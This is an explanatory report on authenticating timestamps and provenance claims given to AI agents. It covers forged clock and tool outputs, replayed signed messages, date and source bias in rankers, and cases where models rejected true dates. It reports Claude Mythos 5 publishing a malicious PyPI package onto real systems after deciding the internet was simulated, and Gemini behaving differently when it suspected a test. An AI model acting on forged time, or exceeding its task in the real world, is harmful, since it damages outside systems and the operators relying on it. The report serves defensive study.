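# Authenticating timestamps and provenance claims given to AI agents

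## How does an AI agent learn what time it is and who wrote what it reads?

An AI agent is a language model run in a loop that can call tools and act on the results. The model takes in a sequence of text and outputs probabilities for what comes next. It has no clock and cannot directly observe who is addressing it. Apart from what the model learned in training, all of an agent's information about the current time or a message's author comes from its input, mostly as unsigned text. Anyone who can write that text can make it false. Authentication means checking whether a stated time came from a reliable clock and whether a message came from its stated sender.

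Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Ring-0 by Default*, name three kinds of decision that depend on an agent's idea of the current time: whether a credential is still valid, whether a rule allows an action yet, and in what order events took place.

### An agent with a certificate to renew

This example combines two of the tasks in that study. A company's web server holds a certificate, a file that lets browsers confirm they have reached the right site. The certificate expires on Wednesday at noon. The company has also declared a change freeze, a period in which nobody may alter its live systems, and the freeze ends on Monday at 09:00. An administrator tells an agent to renew the certificate and to make no changes before the freeze ends.

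That leaves the agent 51 hours in which to act. If it mistakes Saturday for Monday, it changes a live server during the freeze. It could also think it is still Sunday when it is Wednesday afternoon, and wait while visitors' browsers reject the site.

The harness is the ordinary software that assembles the model's input and carries out its tool calls. (Anthropic defines it similarly and also calls it a "scaffold.") The harness first combines the developer's standing instructions, known as the system prompt, with a list of tools and the administrator's request. The model responds with a tool call, such as one to open the file that announces the freeze. The harness opens the file and adds its text to the input as a tool result, which is the text or data that a tool call returns to the model. Then the model runs again on the longer input. Its next tool calls may fetch the certificate's expiry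 date, then the time, and finally run the renewal command.

*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) describes this arrangement as S = (L, T, R), where L is the language model, T the tool runner and R the runtime that connects them. In this report's terms, T and R together are the harness. After each call, the tool's output T_out becomes part of the model's next input L_in. Both are strings over the same alphabet, so a tool's output can't be distinguished by type from the instructions around it.

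A model's context is all the text it receives at one step, whatever its origin. The context grows with every call, up to a fixed limit called the context window. OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* warns that an agent could exhaust this window by making hundreds of tool calls in a single turn. Some text must then be left out. According to OpenAI (2025), ChatGPT's software shortens a conversation that has grown too long, favouring the newest and most relevant parts, perhaps without the user's knowledge. An agent whose harness did the same could lose a freeze notice it had read early in a long job.

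OpenAI's published harmony format, for example, shows what a context looks like to its gpt-oss models, whose weights anyone can download. The context is a single stream of messages, each with a header and content separated by special markers. The first message gives the model's knowledge cutoff (the date its training data ends) and, on the next line, the current date. A tool result is a later message in the stream, with the tool's name in its header.

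### Where the time comes from

Often the date is already in the system prompt when the conversation starts. Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and colleagues (2026) report in *Dating the Model* that the default templates of gpt-oss and Meta's Llama 3.1 insert it above the developer's system prompt, and that companies that serve models over the internet commonly add it on their own servers. The template of Qwen3, another open model, contains no date, but when the researchers called Qwen3 through the provider OpenRouter with an empty system prompt, no tools and no internet access, it returned the current date with a note that this came from the context it had received. In his annotations of the system prompt for Anthropic's Claude 4, the programmer Simon Willison reproduces a line where software fills in the current date.

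So the model's maker, the company that serves it and the agent's developer can all write to this line, but the administrator who typed the request usually doesn't see it. Developers also can't rely on it. Anthropic's *System prompts*, a page about the prompts in the company's own apps, states that updates to those prompts do not apply to the API that developers build on.

Even a genuine date line has limits. In the harmony examples it gives the day but not the hour, so on Monday it doesn't show whether 09:00 has passed. OpenAI's software for composing harmony messages treats it as the conversation's start date, so an agent that started on Friday and is still working on Monday may have Friday's date at the top of its context. Like any other text in the context, the date can also affect a model's answers to questions that have nothing to do with time. When Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues changed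 only the date, one model's accuracy on a set of mathematics problems differed by 14 percentage points between its best and worst dates in 2024.

Timestamps on messages can show an agent how much time has passed during a long conversation. Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2025) point out in *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* that, without timestamps, agents by default don't account for the hours between messages. In their setup, the host system adds the time from its own clock, to the second, at the start of every user, assistant and tool message. They could build the timestamp into the template for open models, but had to put it in the message text for proprietary models, whose templates they couldn't access. In both cases the timestamp is ordinary text, so whoever writes the message can type a lookalike below the real one added by the host system.

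An agent with a shell, a tool that runs typed commands, can also read the machine's clock with the command `date`. The machine's administrator can set that clock, and so can the time servers it synchronises with over the network, or someone who impersonates them. The author of a web page or a memo cannot set it, so this route is much less exposed to planted text than the others.

Other tools, such as a dedicated clock, a calendar service or a monitoring system, can also report the time. The tool's operator sets the value, and anyone who controls the connection to the tool can replace it. So can the harness. Su, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Keep Up with Time?*, gave agents a virtual clock, which the agents reliably consulted when the request left out the date. In one condition, the experimenters put a completed clock call and its result in the record before the model had produced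 anything, so the model read the result of a call it never made. In another, they stated whether the scheduled date had passed, so the model did not have to compare the dates itself. A harness could likewise tell the agent running the certificate job that the freeze is still in force.

An agent also finds dates inside documents, such as the freeze notice, the certificate, the server's logs and any notes it saved last week. Most of these dates concern events and are of no use until the agent knows what day it is, but a memo that opens with "today, Monday" also indicates the current day. Anyone who can edit a document, or put a new one where the agent will look, can supply a false date. The influence of such dates varies. In tests by Li and colleagues, coding agents disregarded a forged date in a note but accepted a forged time from a tool.

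If the model has no other source for the date, it can only guess from its training. The guess starts from the knowledge cutoff, which in the harmony examples is a year before the current date. The model's maker sets the cutoff by choosing the training data, and nobody can change it during the job. The guess may be off by months, so it doesn't help with a window of 51 hours.

### Where names and histories come from

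The agent also needs to know whether the freeze notice came from the release manager, the person in charge of changes to the live systems. RAND's *Data Provenance* uses IBM's definition of provenance as the historical record of where data came from and which processes it passed through. An agent seldom sees such a record. Instead, it reads a provenance claim, a statement of who made a piece of data, when, or how it reached the agent. There may be no record to support the claim.

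The most basic claims are the role tags in message headers. In the October 2025 edition of its Model Spec, a document on how its models should behave, OpenAI lists five roles: system for messages from OpenAI, developer for the application's builder, user for the end user, assistant for the model's own output, and tool for the output of programs. The roles determine which instruction prevails in a conflict, and tool results carry no authority unless a higher-ranking instruction grants them some. The application sets the role, so a developer can submit "assistant" messages that the model never produced. The user role is also a catch-all for other data. A tag shows which channel the harness assigned to a piece of text, and is only as accurate as the harness. Outsiders normally have no access to the tags, but they may not need it. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) found in *Prompt Injection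 as Role Confusion* that models identify the speaker more by how a passage sounds than by its tag.

Sender names appear one level lower, inside the messages. They include the "From" line of an email, the display name in a team chat and the label on a report from a sub-agent, which is an agent that another agent starts to do part of its work. The harness writes the sub-agent's label, but the sub-agent writes the report below it and can imitate a label there. None of the three coding agents that Li and colleagues examined (Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI) authenticates the sender.

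A correct source label can be mistaken for evidence of who wrote the content. If the agent fetches the freeze notice from the company's internal website, the harness labels the result with the name of the browsing tool, which identifies what returned the page but not who wrote it. To judge who wrote it, the agent can use the byline, which the page's author supplied, or the web address, which shows where the page was but not who could edit it. File names are even weaker evidence, since anyone with access to the folder can create a file with an official-sounding name.

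Saved session records are claims about the agent's own past. The harness keeps a transcript of each session and, in many products, a store of notes, and later loads them into the context. An agent that resumes the certificate job on Sunday learns from the transcript what the administrator told it on Friday. The harness writes these files, but any person or program with write access to the user's folders can change them, and the agent often can too, using its own tools.

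### What cryptography can check

Five devices do most of the work in checking claims of this kind.

A hash is a short, fixed-length value that a public formula computes from a file of any size. The widely used SHA-256 produces a hash of 256 bits. The same file always gives the same hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two different files with the same SHA-256 hash. But anyone can compute a hash, so an attacker who replaces the freeze notice can also replace the hash printed beside it. Comparing hashes is therefore useful only if the reader got the original hash by a safer route.

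A message authentication code (MAC) adds a secret key k, which the sender and verifier share. The sender computes t = MAC(k, m) and attaches it to the message m. The verifier recomputes the value from the message that arrived and compares the two. Someone without k cannot produce a matching t for an altered message. Because both parties hold k, an outsider cannot tell from t which of them computed it.

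A digital signature scheme uses two keys. The signer uses a private key sk to compute a signature s = Sign(sk, m) on a message m, and anyone with the matching public key pk can check it by running Verify(pk, m, s). The company could give the release manager's public key to every agent it runs without enabling any of them to sign a freeze notice.

The verifier still has to know whose public key it is. It can learn this from a certificate, such as the web server's. A certificate is a statement, signed by an authority the verifier already trusts, that a public key belongs to a given name between a start date and an end date. Checking one depends on the time, because a program whose clock is wrong may accept an expired certificate or reject a valid one. An agent therefore needs to know roughly what time it is before it fetches the time over a connection secured by certificates.

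A nonce is an unpredictable value used once. The agent sends a new nonce with its request, and the other side includes it in its signed reply. Nobody could have known the nonce earlier, so the signature cannot be older than the request.

### Origin, integrity, freshness and truth

Suppose the release manager signs the freeze notice and the signature verifies. The agent then has good evidence of the notice's origin (someone with the manager's private key signed it) and its integrity (nobody has altered it since).

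Verifying a notice does not establish its freshness, the property that a message was made recently enough for the decision at hand. A notice for last month's freeze still verifies, and so does one that the manager withdrew an hour ago. The acceptable age depends on the decision. A clock reading from yesterday is recent enough for checking a certificate with two months left, but not for deciding whether a freeze that ends this morning is over. A nonce can establish freshness when the agent asks a question and waits for the reply, but it is less useful for a notice that somebody posted days earlier.

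The notice can be wrong even if its signature is valid. The manager may have typed Monday and meant Tuesday, or the company may have extended the freeze by telephone. Cryptographic checks can't detect either problem, and an unsigned chat message with the correct day would be more useful to the agent than the signed notice.

An attacker has four basic ways to interfere:

| Attack | What the attacker does | In the certificate job |
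|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Supplies a false input that passes for a genuine one | On Saturday a fake clock service returns Monday 10:00, and the agent alters the server during the freeze. |
| Jamming | Prevents genuine inputs from arriving, by radio noise or by blocking messages | Nothing from the time server gets through, and the agent falls back on the old date in its system prompt. |
| Replay | Presents a genuine old message as if it were new | The manager's signed "freeze lifted" message from last month turns up again on Saturday. |
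| Delay | Holds back a genuine message without changing it | A signed extension of the freeze, sent on Sunday, reaches the agent on Monday afternoon, after the renewal. |

A signature check with the right public key would expose the fake clock service. The check would still accept the replayed and delayed messages, because the manager signed both. Under jamming, the agent has no message to check.

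## Do agents act on a false date?

Spoofing the time helps an attacker only if it changes what the agent does. Li and colleagues list the decisions at risk, which involve validity windows, time-gated rules and the order of events in a record. The size and direction of the error needed to change a decision vary among these.

### Decisions that depend on the time

A certificate or login token is valid from a start time b to an end time e. A program accepts it if b ≤ t ≤ e, where t is what the program takes to be the current time. To change the outcome, an attacker has to move t across b or e. In the certificate job, moving t past e might lead the agent to attempt an emergency renewal during the freeze.

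A time-gated rule, such as "no changes before Monday at 09:00", sets a single cutoff. At noon on Saturday, a forged time would have to be at least 45 hours ahead to make the agent act too early. A slow clock makes the agent wait longer than necessary, but the delay does no harm until the certificate expires.

Much smaller errors can change the order of events. If the agent renews the certificate at 08:55 on Monday and the record gives 09:05, an investigator will conclude that it respected the freeze. Li and colleagues point out that an agent's transcript is also its audit log, so wrong times in it would misplace the agent's own actions. An error that shifts every entry equally keeps the entries in order, but mixing entries from clocks that disagree can put them out of order.

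### A date in a note and a time from a tool

In experiment E8, Li and colleagues tested two scenarios, a certificate renewal and a change freeze. They used Claude Code 2.1.289, Codex CLI 0.160.0 and Gemini CLI 0.62.0, all connected to the same model, gpt-6.1-sol, through a local relay. Each run began in a fresh container with no internet access, and the agents received their task on the command line and worked unattended. The researchers judged each run by inspecting the container afterwards rather than relying on the tools' output, because one tool had printed "deleted" for a command that the harness had refused.

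In the first test, a note contained a forged date. Three agents each did two tasks five times, for 30 runs in total. No agent acted on the forged date in any run. Each agent ran the `date` command and used the machine's clock.

In the second test, a tool returned a forged time, and the agents accepted it in all 15 runs. In 15 control runs, the tool returned the true time and the agents used the correct date, so their date did come from the tool. The timestamps in the transcripts matched the system clock in 15 of 15 runs. A forged tool result can therefore mislead the model without reordering the transcript. Reordering it would require changing the transcript itself or the machine's clock.

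Li and colleagues had expected, from documentation alone, that any text in the context could set the date. After E8 they narrowed the claim to times that a tool returns. They say the notes failed because the agent could run `date`. But none of the three harnesses required the agents to run it, so a different model might not. No agent checked the tool's output against a second source.

The researchers also measured slightly different things in the two tests, counting the agent's actions in the test with notes and how often it accepted the time in the test with the tool. An agent that believes on Saturday that it is Monday would presumably go ahead with the renewal, but the researchers don't report how often that happened.

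An agent may be more likely to act on a tool result than on a note because the tool result looks like better evidence. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, gave four models from the GPT-5.6 and Claude 5 families multiple-choice questions that the models could answer correctly, and added a claim in favour of a wrong answer. The models adopted the wrong answer more often when the claim's source seemed reliable, and the output of a lookup tool was particularly persuasive. Most of the models were swayed nearly as much when the user only reported that the tool had returned this answer. If dates work the same way, a note that looks like a clock reading might persuade an agent that would ignore a bare date.

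The models in that study also differed widely. Claude Sonnet 5 adopted the position of a trustworthy-seeming source in 98% of cases, and Claude Opus 5 in 27%, so other models may not behave like gpt-6.1-sol.

### Agents without a shell

Many agents, such as a booking assistant on a website, have no shell and can't run `date`. If a clock tool gives such an agent a false time, the agent has nothing to check it against, as Li and colleagues note.

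Su and colleagues came close to testing this case with a virtual clock, although they built it for another purpose. They set the clock to a day before or after an appointment on the user's record, and the models had no other clock to consult. Four of the five models showed their reasoning. When the clock was set to a day after the appointment, these four consulted it in 105 of 112 replies, and in 104 of those 105 they took its date as the actual date, stating in their reasoning that the appointment date had passed.

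Their advice was less predictable. Of the 92 such replies that the judges could classify, 42 still told the user to prepare for the appointment. So accepting a time, whether true or false, will not always change what an agent does. When the harness stated outright that the appointment date had passed, none of 189 replies treated the appointment as still to come. Su and colleagues always kept that statement consistent with their clock. A false statement, such as "the freeze has ended", could well be more effective than a false clock reading.

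Agents also check the clock less often when the user's request contains a date. The four models called the clock in 30 of 168 replies with a date in the request and in 157 of 168 without one. The date matched the clock, so skipping the check did no harm here, but with a false date it would leave the error in place. In E8, every agent still ran `date` despite the forged date in a note. The position of the date, the model or the task may explain the difference, and neither study varied these together.

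Li and colleagues recommend that the harness supply the time and evaluate time-dependent rules outside the model, but they put a trusted clock in the lowest of their three priority groups.

### How much 15 runs can settle

A result of 15 out of 15 looks conclusive, but it leaves a wide range of true rates open. The Wilson interval is a standard way to calculate that range. At the 95% level, it contains every true rate p that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed rate, with the standard error computed from p. When all n runs agree, the observed rate is 1 and the condition is

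1 − p ≤ 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n).

Squaring both sides and dividing by 1 − p gives 1 − p ≤ 3.84p/n, and therefore

p ≥ n/(n + 3.84).

For five runs the lower bound is 0.57. Li and colleagues quote this figure, and so claim only that no exception occurred in five runs. For 15 runs the bound is 0.80, so the result is compatible with agents that reject a forged tool time one time in five. For the notes, where there were no failures in 30 runs, the same formula gives an upper bound of 11% on the true failure rate. An attacker who can plant notes for many agents might be satisfied with a much lower rate.

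These bounds assume that the runs are independent, which is doubtful. The 15 runs are five repetitions on each of three agents, all with one model. If repetitions on the same agent always give the same result, E8 has only three independent observations of the forged tool time. The last column of the table counts each combination of agent and task once.

| Test in E8 | Result | 95% range, all runs independent | 95% range, one observation per combination |
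|---|---|---|---|
| Forged date in a note | 0 of 30 acted on it | 0–11% | 0–39% |
| Forged time from a tool | 15 of 15 accepted it | 80–100% | 44–100% |
| True time from a tool | 15 of 15 used the correct date | 80–100% | 44–100% |

The ranges for the note and the forged tool time don't overlap in either column, so the difference between them is much better supported than either rate. Raising the lower bound to 99% would take 381 agreeing runs. More runs of the same kind would still provide little evidence about other models, because E8 tested only one.

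### False dates on documents

An agent that knows the correct day can still go wrong if a document has a false date. Suppose the agent searches the company's files for the current freeze notice and finds several. Choosing the one with the latest date is usually sensible, since a new notice replaces an old one, but it lets anyone who can change the date on an old notice influence the agent's choice.

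Fang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?*, measured this influence in reranking, a step in which a language model reorders the results of a simpler search engine. They took 53 queries from one standard test collection and 76 from another, and had each model rank 100 passages per query. Then they added an invented publication date before each passage, left the text unchanged, and had the model rank the passages again. The passage that had ranked last was dated 1 January 2025, and each passage above it was dated one year earlier, back to 1926 for the first.

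The tests covered GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4o, two sizes of Llama 3 and two sizes of Qwen2.5. With the dates added, passages moved 1.8 to 5.3 places in the ranking on average, depending on the model and the collection. The largest move was 95 places, with GPT-3.5-turbo, and every model moved at least one passage by 61 places or more. The mean year of the top ten passages rose by 0.8 years (Qwen2.5-72B) to 4.8 years (the smaller Llama 3).

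The shift in years is small for this design. The original top ten were dated 1926 to 1935, so a model that sorted purely by date, newest first, would have raised the mean by 90 years. The measure is also biased upwards, because the top ten started with the oldest dates and any reshuffling makes it newer on average. The extra line of text could cause some reshuffling by itself, and the design has no control run with the same date on every passage. Ranks 11 to 20 are better evidence, because their mean year could have moved either way. It rose for every model on both collections, though not always by a statistically significant amount.

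In a second test, four of the models chose between two passages that human assessors had rated equally relevant. Fang and colleagues then dated the passage the model had preferred 1980 and the other 2025, and asked again. On average the choice reversed in 9% of pairs for Qwen2.5-72B, 12% for the smaller Qwen2.5, 21% for the larger Llama 3 and 25% for the smaller one. They didn't try putting the newer date on the preferred passage, so some of these reversals may be noise.

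All seven models date from 2024 or earlier, and the larger model in each family was generally steadier. The numbers are therefore a poor guide to the models agents use now.

### Tests on later models

*The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026) used a better-balanced design, though again with older models. Six models chose the better of two texts, one labelled as from 1950 and the other as from 2025, and then judged the same pair with the labels swapped. On creative writing, the "2025" label raised a text's win rate by between 9 percentage points (Gemini 2.0 Flash) and 71 (Claude 3 Haiku). The models had to explain their choices, and most never mentioned the date. A developer who reads an agent's explanations would therefore often miss the influence of a false date.

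The most informative later test concerns collection dates, which record when a tool fetched a copy of a page and which appear in the output of real web-reading tools. *Collection-Date Assignment Redirects Answers in Temporal QA* (Oh, Jwa and colleagues, 2026) gave models an older and a newer version of a Wikipedia page and asked about a date when the newer version was already in place. In one example, the question is about an ice hockey player's team on 16 July 2025. The older version lists the Columbus Blue Jackets, and the newer one lists the Boston Bruins. In one condition, the newer version had a collection date of 16 July and the older one had 17 July. The other condition swapped these two dates but left unchanged the texts and the timestamps that showed which version was newer.

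This exchange lowered the accuracy of five open models by 38 to 51 percentage points on 595 pages. Qwen2.5-72B fell from 77% to 28%. Telling the models not to select by collection time barely helped, and accuracy still fell by 38 to 51 points on a separate set of 128 pages. On invented records, where the models could not rely on remembered facts, accuracy fell by more than 90 points.

A general preference for recent dates can't explain this result, because swapping two dates that were both months after the question lowered scores by at most about 6 points. The models seem to have favoured the version whose collection date was at or near the date in the question. The comparable risk in the certificate job is an old freeze notice that the agent's browsing tool fetched today.

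The effect almost disappeared in two much stronger models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. They lost 0.4 to 2.3 points on the 128 pages, too little to distinguish from zero. On the invented records, both answered every question correctly at their high reasoning setting. At the low setting, Claude Fable 5.1 lost 14 points, mainly because its answers were longer than the strict scoring allowed. The correct answer appeared in 99.6% of its responses.

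Both of these models always reason before they answer, so Oh and colleagues could not tell whether reasoning made the difference. Tests on smaller models gave mixed results. Turning reasoning on reduced Qwen3.5-35B's loss from 30 to 11 points, but Nemotron-3-Nano, which also reasoned, lost 52 points.

None of these studies repeats the reranking test on a 2026 model. Given Oh and colleagues' results, the strongest models would probably resist an invented date better than the 2024 models did. But an agent's search may use a smaller, cheaper model to rank the results, and the main model never receives the results that the smaller model leaves out.

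Some search systems also deliberately favour recent documents, because outdated ones can cause errors. Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026), in *Stale-Document Poisoning*, found that outdated documents turned 30% of a Llama model's correct answers into wrong ones, and 37% of a Qwen model's. A reranker that took the date into account reduced such errors by 4.6 to 10 points when the dates were accurate. False dates could make the same reranker move an outdated document up the list.

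### Invented source names

Tests with invented sources follow the same pattern as those with invented dates. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) wrote pairs of tables that disagreed about one fact, such as the birth date of a fictional person. They attributed the tables to fictional newspapers, government agencies, social media users and private individuals. Because the facts and sources were invented, the models could not rely on anything they had learned about either.

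To measure the effect of a source, they compared the probability that a model gave to answer A with and without the attributions:

source preference = P(A | tables with sources) − P(A | tables without sources).

All 13 open models preferred a table with an invented source to one marked as having no source. When both tables had sources, the models as a group ranked government agencies first, newspapers second and individuals last, and 11 of the 13 preferred both kinds of institution to both kinds of individual. Invented circulation figures and follower counts also raised a source's influence. However, repeating a claim from a less credible source could reverse the preference, so an attacker without an official-sounding name could instead post the same statement several times.

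*In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) found that real source names also influence models. When equivalent content carried the names of actual news outlets, journals and shops, several of the 12 models showed consistent preferences. Telling the models to ignore the source mostly didn't work. The paper warns that attackers could impersonate a trusted brand, and the models' uneven recognition of names adds to that risk. GPT-4.1 Nano chose the Associated Press's fact-checking service 80% of the time under its full name, but only 53% of the time under its handle on X.

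The models in both studies date from 2025 or earlier, and most are small. Neither study tested an agent that could check whether a source exists. In the certificate job, such an agent could search the staff directory for the name on the freeze notice. A match would show that the release manager exists, but not that the manager wrote the notice.

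## Why do models sometimes disregard true evidence about the date or their surroundings?

The coding agents that Li and colleagues tested accepted a false time from a tool. Models also sometimes reject a true date, or read it but don't use it. In the certificate job, an agent that dismisses a genuine clock reading on Wednesday could let the certificate expire even if no attacker is involved.

### Gemini 3 and the year 2025

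On 17 November 2025, a day before Google released its model Gemini 3, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried it and could not convince it that the year was 2025. According to Storyboard18's *Google’s Gemini 3 fell into ‘temporal shock’* (2025), the model kept answering that it was still 2024, the last year its training data covered. *Gemini 3 Pro Is a Vast Intelligence With No Spine* quotes Karpathy's account. He gave the model articles and images from 2025, and it replied that they were all fakes he had made with generative AI, citing tiny details in image thumbnails as proof. Karpathy then noticed that he had left the Google Search tool off. After he turned it on, the model searched the web and accepted the date.

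The articles and the search results contained much the same news, but the articles came from the user and the search results came from Google's own search tool. A user can forge a screenshot, so some suspicion of one is reasonable, but forging the search tool's output is much harder. Preferring tool results misled the agents in Li and colleagues' test, but it led Gemini to the right answer here. Karpathy also thought he might have had an early version with an outdated system prompt. If that prompt contained an old date, the model was putting its operator's information ahead of its user's, which is usually correct.

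Search did not always resolve Gemini's doubts about the date. *Gemini 3 Pro Is a Vast Intelligence With No Spine* also mentions a user of the code editor Cursor who often saw Gemini express doubt that it was November 2025, and sometimes about its search results too. In February 2026, forum users who opened the model's reasoning found it treating current news as satire, a hypothetical scenario or a test of how it handled such material. Its final answers were nearly always reasonable, so someone who read only those could easily have missed the problem.

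In another case the error did affect the work. *Gemini Pro in Antigravity thinks 2026 is in the future*, a post on Google's developer forum, describes using Gemini in Google's coding tool to convert a website. The model offered to add references for some claims about a war, but the links it supplied didn't exist. It then explained that it had assumed 2026 was in the future. All of these reports come from people who happened to notice something odd, so they don't show how common the error is, and none of them concerns Gemini 4.

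A model's suspicion that a situation is unreal may also affect how it behaves. Google DeepMind's interpretability team ran Gemini through three sets of ethical tests. In one scenario, a clinic needs complete patient records for an audit, but some of the data are missing. A second language model read Gemini's reasoning and noted what kind of situation Gemini thought it was in. Gemini acted unethically less often than average when it suspected a trap or a safety test, and more often when it thought the scenario was a puzzle or a simulation.

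The team reports an association and does not claim that the suspicion caused the behaviour. Gemini was also right that the scenarios were invented. The same suspicion could be a problem in a real system, where an agent might mistake Monday's date for part of a story and the change freeze for an obstacle in a game.

### Two versions of the current year

van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, offer a possible explanation for a model that can state today's date and still treat today's news as fiction. They measured a model's current year in two ways.

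One measure uses grammar. The researchers gave a model the opening words "In 1960 there" and recorded the probability of each possible next word. "Was" implies that 1960 is in the past, and "will" that it is still to come. They repeated this for every year in a range, adding up the probabilities of the past forms (was, were) and of the present and future forms (is, are, will). The model's "associative" current year is the first year y for which

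P(past form | y) < P(present or future form | y).

For the other measure, the researchers ask the model for the current year in ten different wordings and call the average answer the "declarative" current year.

Models acquire the associative year and the declarative year at different stages of training. The associative year comes from the first stage, in which a model learns to predict ordinary text. In 13 models that had completed only this stage, it was on average 0.85 years away from the end of the training data. The declarative year becomes stable later, when developers fine-tune the model on example conversations. Before fine-tuning, the answers of OLMo2-1B, a small open model, had a standard deviation of 15 years across the ten wordings, but afterwards it answered 2023 every time.

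The researchers then tried to change the year by writing "The current year is" in the system prompt, followed by one of 351 target years from 1900 to 2250. A version of OLMo2-1B that they had fine-tuned with such a line gave the target year in 94.6% of cases, but its verb tenses matched the target in only 1.7%. The best of nine newer models, Qwen3.5-27B, gave the target year every time, and its verb tenses matched the target in 53% of cases.

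Changing the model itself did not reliably move both years either. The researchers fine-tuned eight copies on data with every year shifted by a fixed amount. All eight then stated a year within one year of the target, but only one matched it exactly in its verbs. Editing the model's weights directly could move either year, but each edit left the other year almost unchanged.

Experiments on the model's internal activity also suggest that verb tense and the stated year are handled separately. In the larger OLMo2-7B, the researchers could change the verb's tense by altering a single direction in the activity at the last token of the year. They found no consistent pathway of this kind for the stated year.

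A date line may get a model to state the right year but leave some of its outdated expectations in place. We can only guess whether this happened in Gemini, because van Adrichem and colleagues tested only open models, and choosing a verb tense is a different task from judging whether a news article is real.

The 1.7% figure also overstates the problem for a working agent. Under prompting, the year implied by OLMo2-1B's verbs stayed between 2019 and 2030, so at most 12 of the 351 targets could have matched. Most targets were decades or centuries from the training data, whereas an agent usually has to accept a date a year or two after its training ends. Of the eight targets for which the paper gives individual results, only 2029 falls within the ten years after the training data, and the verbs did shift to 2029 for that target.

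There is also evidence that a stated year can affect which facts a model recalls. *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* (Niwa, Kaneko and Inui, 2026) studied sentences such as "In 2010, Cristiano Ronaldo played for", where the right answer changes with the year. The researchers copied a model's internal state at the subject's name from one version of a sentence into a version with a different year. In all four open models tested, this moved the prediction towards the answer for the year in the first version. But the study used only years from 2010 to 2020 and questions the models already answered correctly. A model has no stored facts to select for a date after its training ends.

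### True timestamps that go unused

A model may also accept a true time and then fail to act on it. Suppose the agent reads the freeze notice on Friday, and on Monday morning the administrator asks in the same conversation whether the freeze is still on. The agent should open the notice again, in case someone has extended the freeze. If the administrator asks two minutes after the agent first reads the notice, the agent can answer without reopening it.

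Cheng and colleagues tested this kind of decision with 1,864 conversations in 76 scenarios, ranging from archival records to stock prices. Each conversation ended with a question that an earlier tool result could answer if that result was still valid. The researchers made three versions of each conversation, with a short, medium or long gap before the last question. At least five people judged whether the agent should answer directly or call the tool again, and the researchers kept the 3,016 samples with clear judgements.

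They scored each model by averaging two rates:

score = ½ × (share of needed calls made + share of unneeded calls avoided).

A model that always calls the tool scores ½ × (1 + 0) = 50%, the same as random guessing. Without timestamps, the best of 18 models scored just above 55%. Low scores are unavoidable in that case because the three versions of a conversation are identical. Even with timestamps, no model scored above 65%. Most models called tools more often, whether or not the time gap made a new call necessary.

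The models mostly seem to have ignored the times. Six Qwen3 models mentioned a timestamp in their written reasoning in only 1% to 3% of cases. Difficulty subtracting one time from another doesn't explain the results, because scores hardly improved when the researchers stated the length of the gap outright. Models called tools more often in longer conversations, with or without timestamps, which suggests that they used the number of messages as a rough substitute for elapsed time.

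A general reminder to be aware of elapsed time had little effect. Detailed rules with examples helped OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini considerably, but helped most other models very little. Further training on part of the data greatly improved every open model the researchers trained, so models can learn the skill. The 18 models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may do better.

### Claude on the real internet

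Errors about a model's surroundings have had more serious consequences. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) describes tests in which Claude models had to break into a fictional company's machine and find hidden text. The prompts told the models that they were in a simulation and had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular, the company that built the tests, knew this. The models broke into real organisations' systems. In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident and published a longer analysis of the first three.

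In the incident that most concerned Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5 learned that the fictional company's staff would install a Python package that did not yet exist. It wrote a malicious package with that name and published it on PyPI, the public repository for Python software, and 15 outside systems installed it. Early in the run, the model noted in its reasoning that this would be a real attack if the internet were real. It then concluded that the internet was simulated. It did not recognise the genuine certificate authorities behind its connections, and it took the systems' correct 2026 date as proof that the environment was staged.

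The date argument, which resembles Gemini's, came up again in stress tests that Anthropic built later. In one test, a Claude model reasoned that the year was 2025, so certificates dated 2026 must be fake. The test was indeed a simulation, but the model was wrong about the year.

Anthropic tested whether Mythos 5 could recognise the evidence by showing each tool result from the incident to a separate copy of the model, without the rest of the transcript. The copies classified 79% of the results as signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had described only 1% that way in its reasoning. It had treated 72% as part of the simulation and had not addressed the question for the other 27%.

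The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the researchers asked the copies whether each result was real, while the model in the incident was not asked and did not always comment. But excluding the results on which that model took no position raises the 1% only to about 1.5%, so the difference in method explains little of the gap.

Some of the gap could be reasonable, since the copies had not read the operator's statement that everything was simulated. Bayes' rule shows how far such a statement should count. Let each L be the number of times more likely a piece of evidence is on the real internet than in a simulation. For independent pieces of evidence,

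odds of "real" afterwards = odds of "real" before × L₁ × L₂ × … × Lₙ.

A model that trusts its operator might start with a 1% chance that the internet is real, or odds of 1 to 99. Ten independent observations, each twice as likely on the real internet as in a simulation, multiply the odds by 1,024 and raise the chance to about 91%. But if the model assumes a simulation elaborate enough to produce anything it might find, every observation has a likelihood ratio (L) of 1, and no amount of evidence changes the odds. Mythos 5 came close to this when it found many real internet domains and called them a very elaborate simulation.

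The operator's statement also cannot explain why the model's answers changed during the run, because the prompt stayed the same. Anthropic paused the transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Soon after deciding to upload the package, the model acknowledged that they might in up to 88% of answers. That share fell to about 15% by action 250 and was near zero when the model published the package, around action 1,400.

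Anthropic suspects a kind of momentum, in which the model's own recent activity influences it more than other information does. In replays, a reminder to stay within the task's named systems stopped the model 90% of the time when it was the latest message, and 40% of the time when it came three turns earlier.

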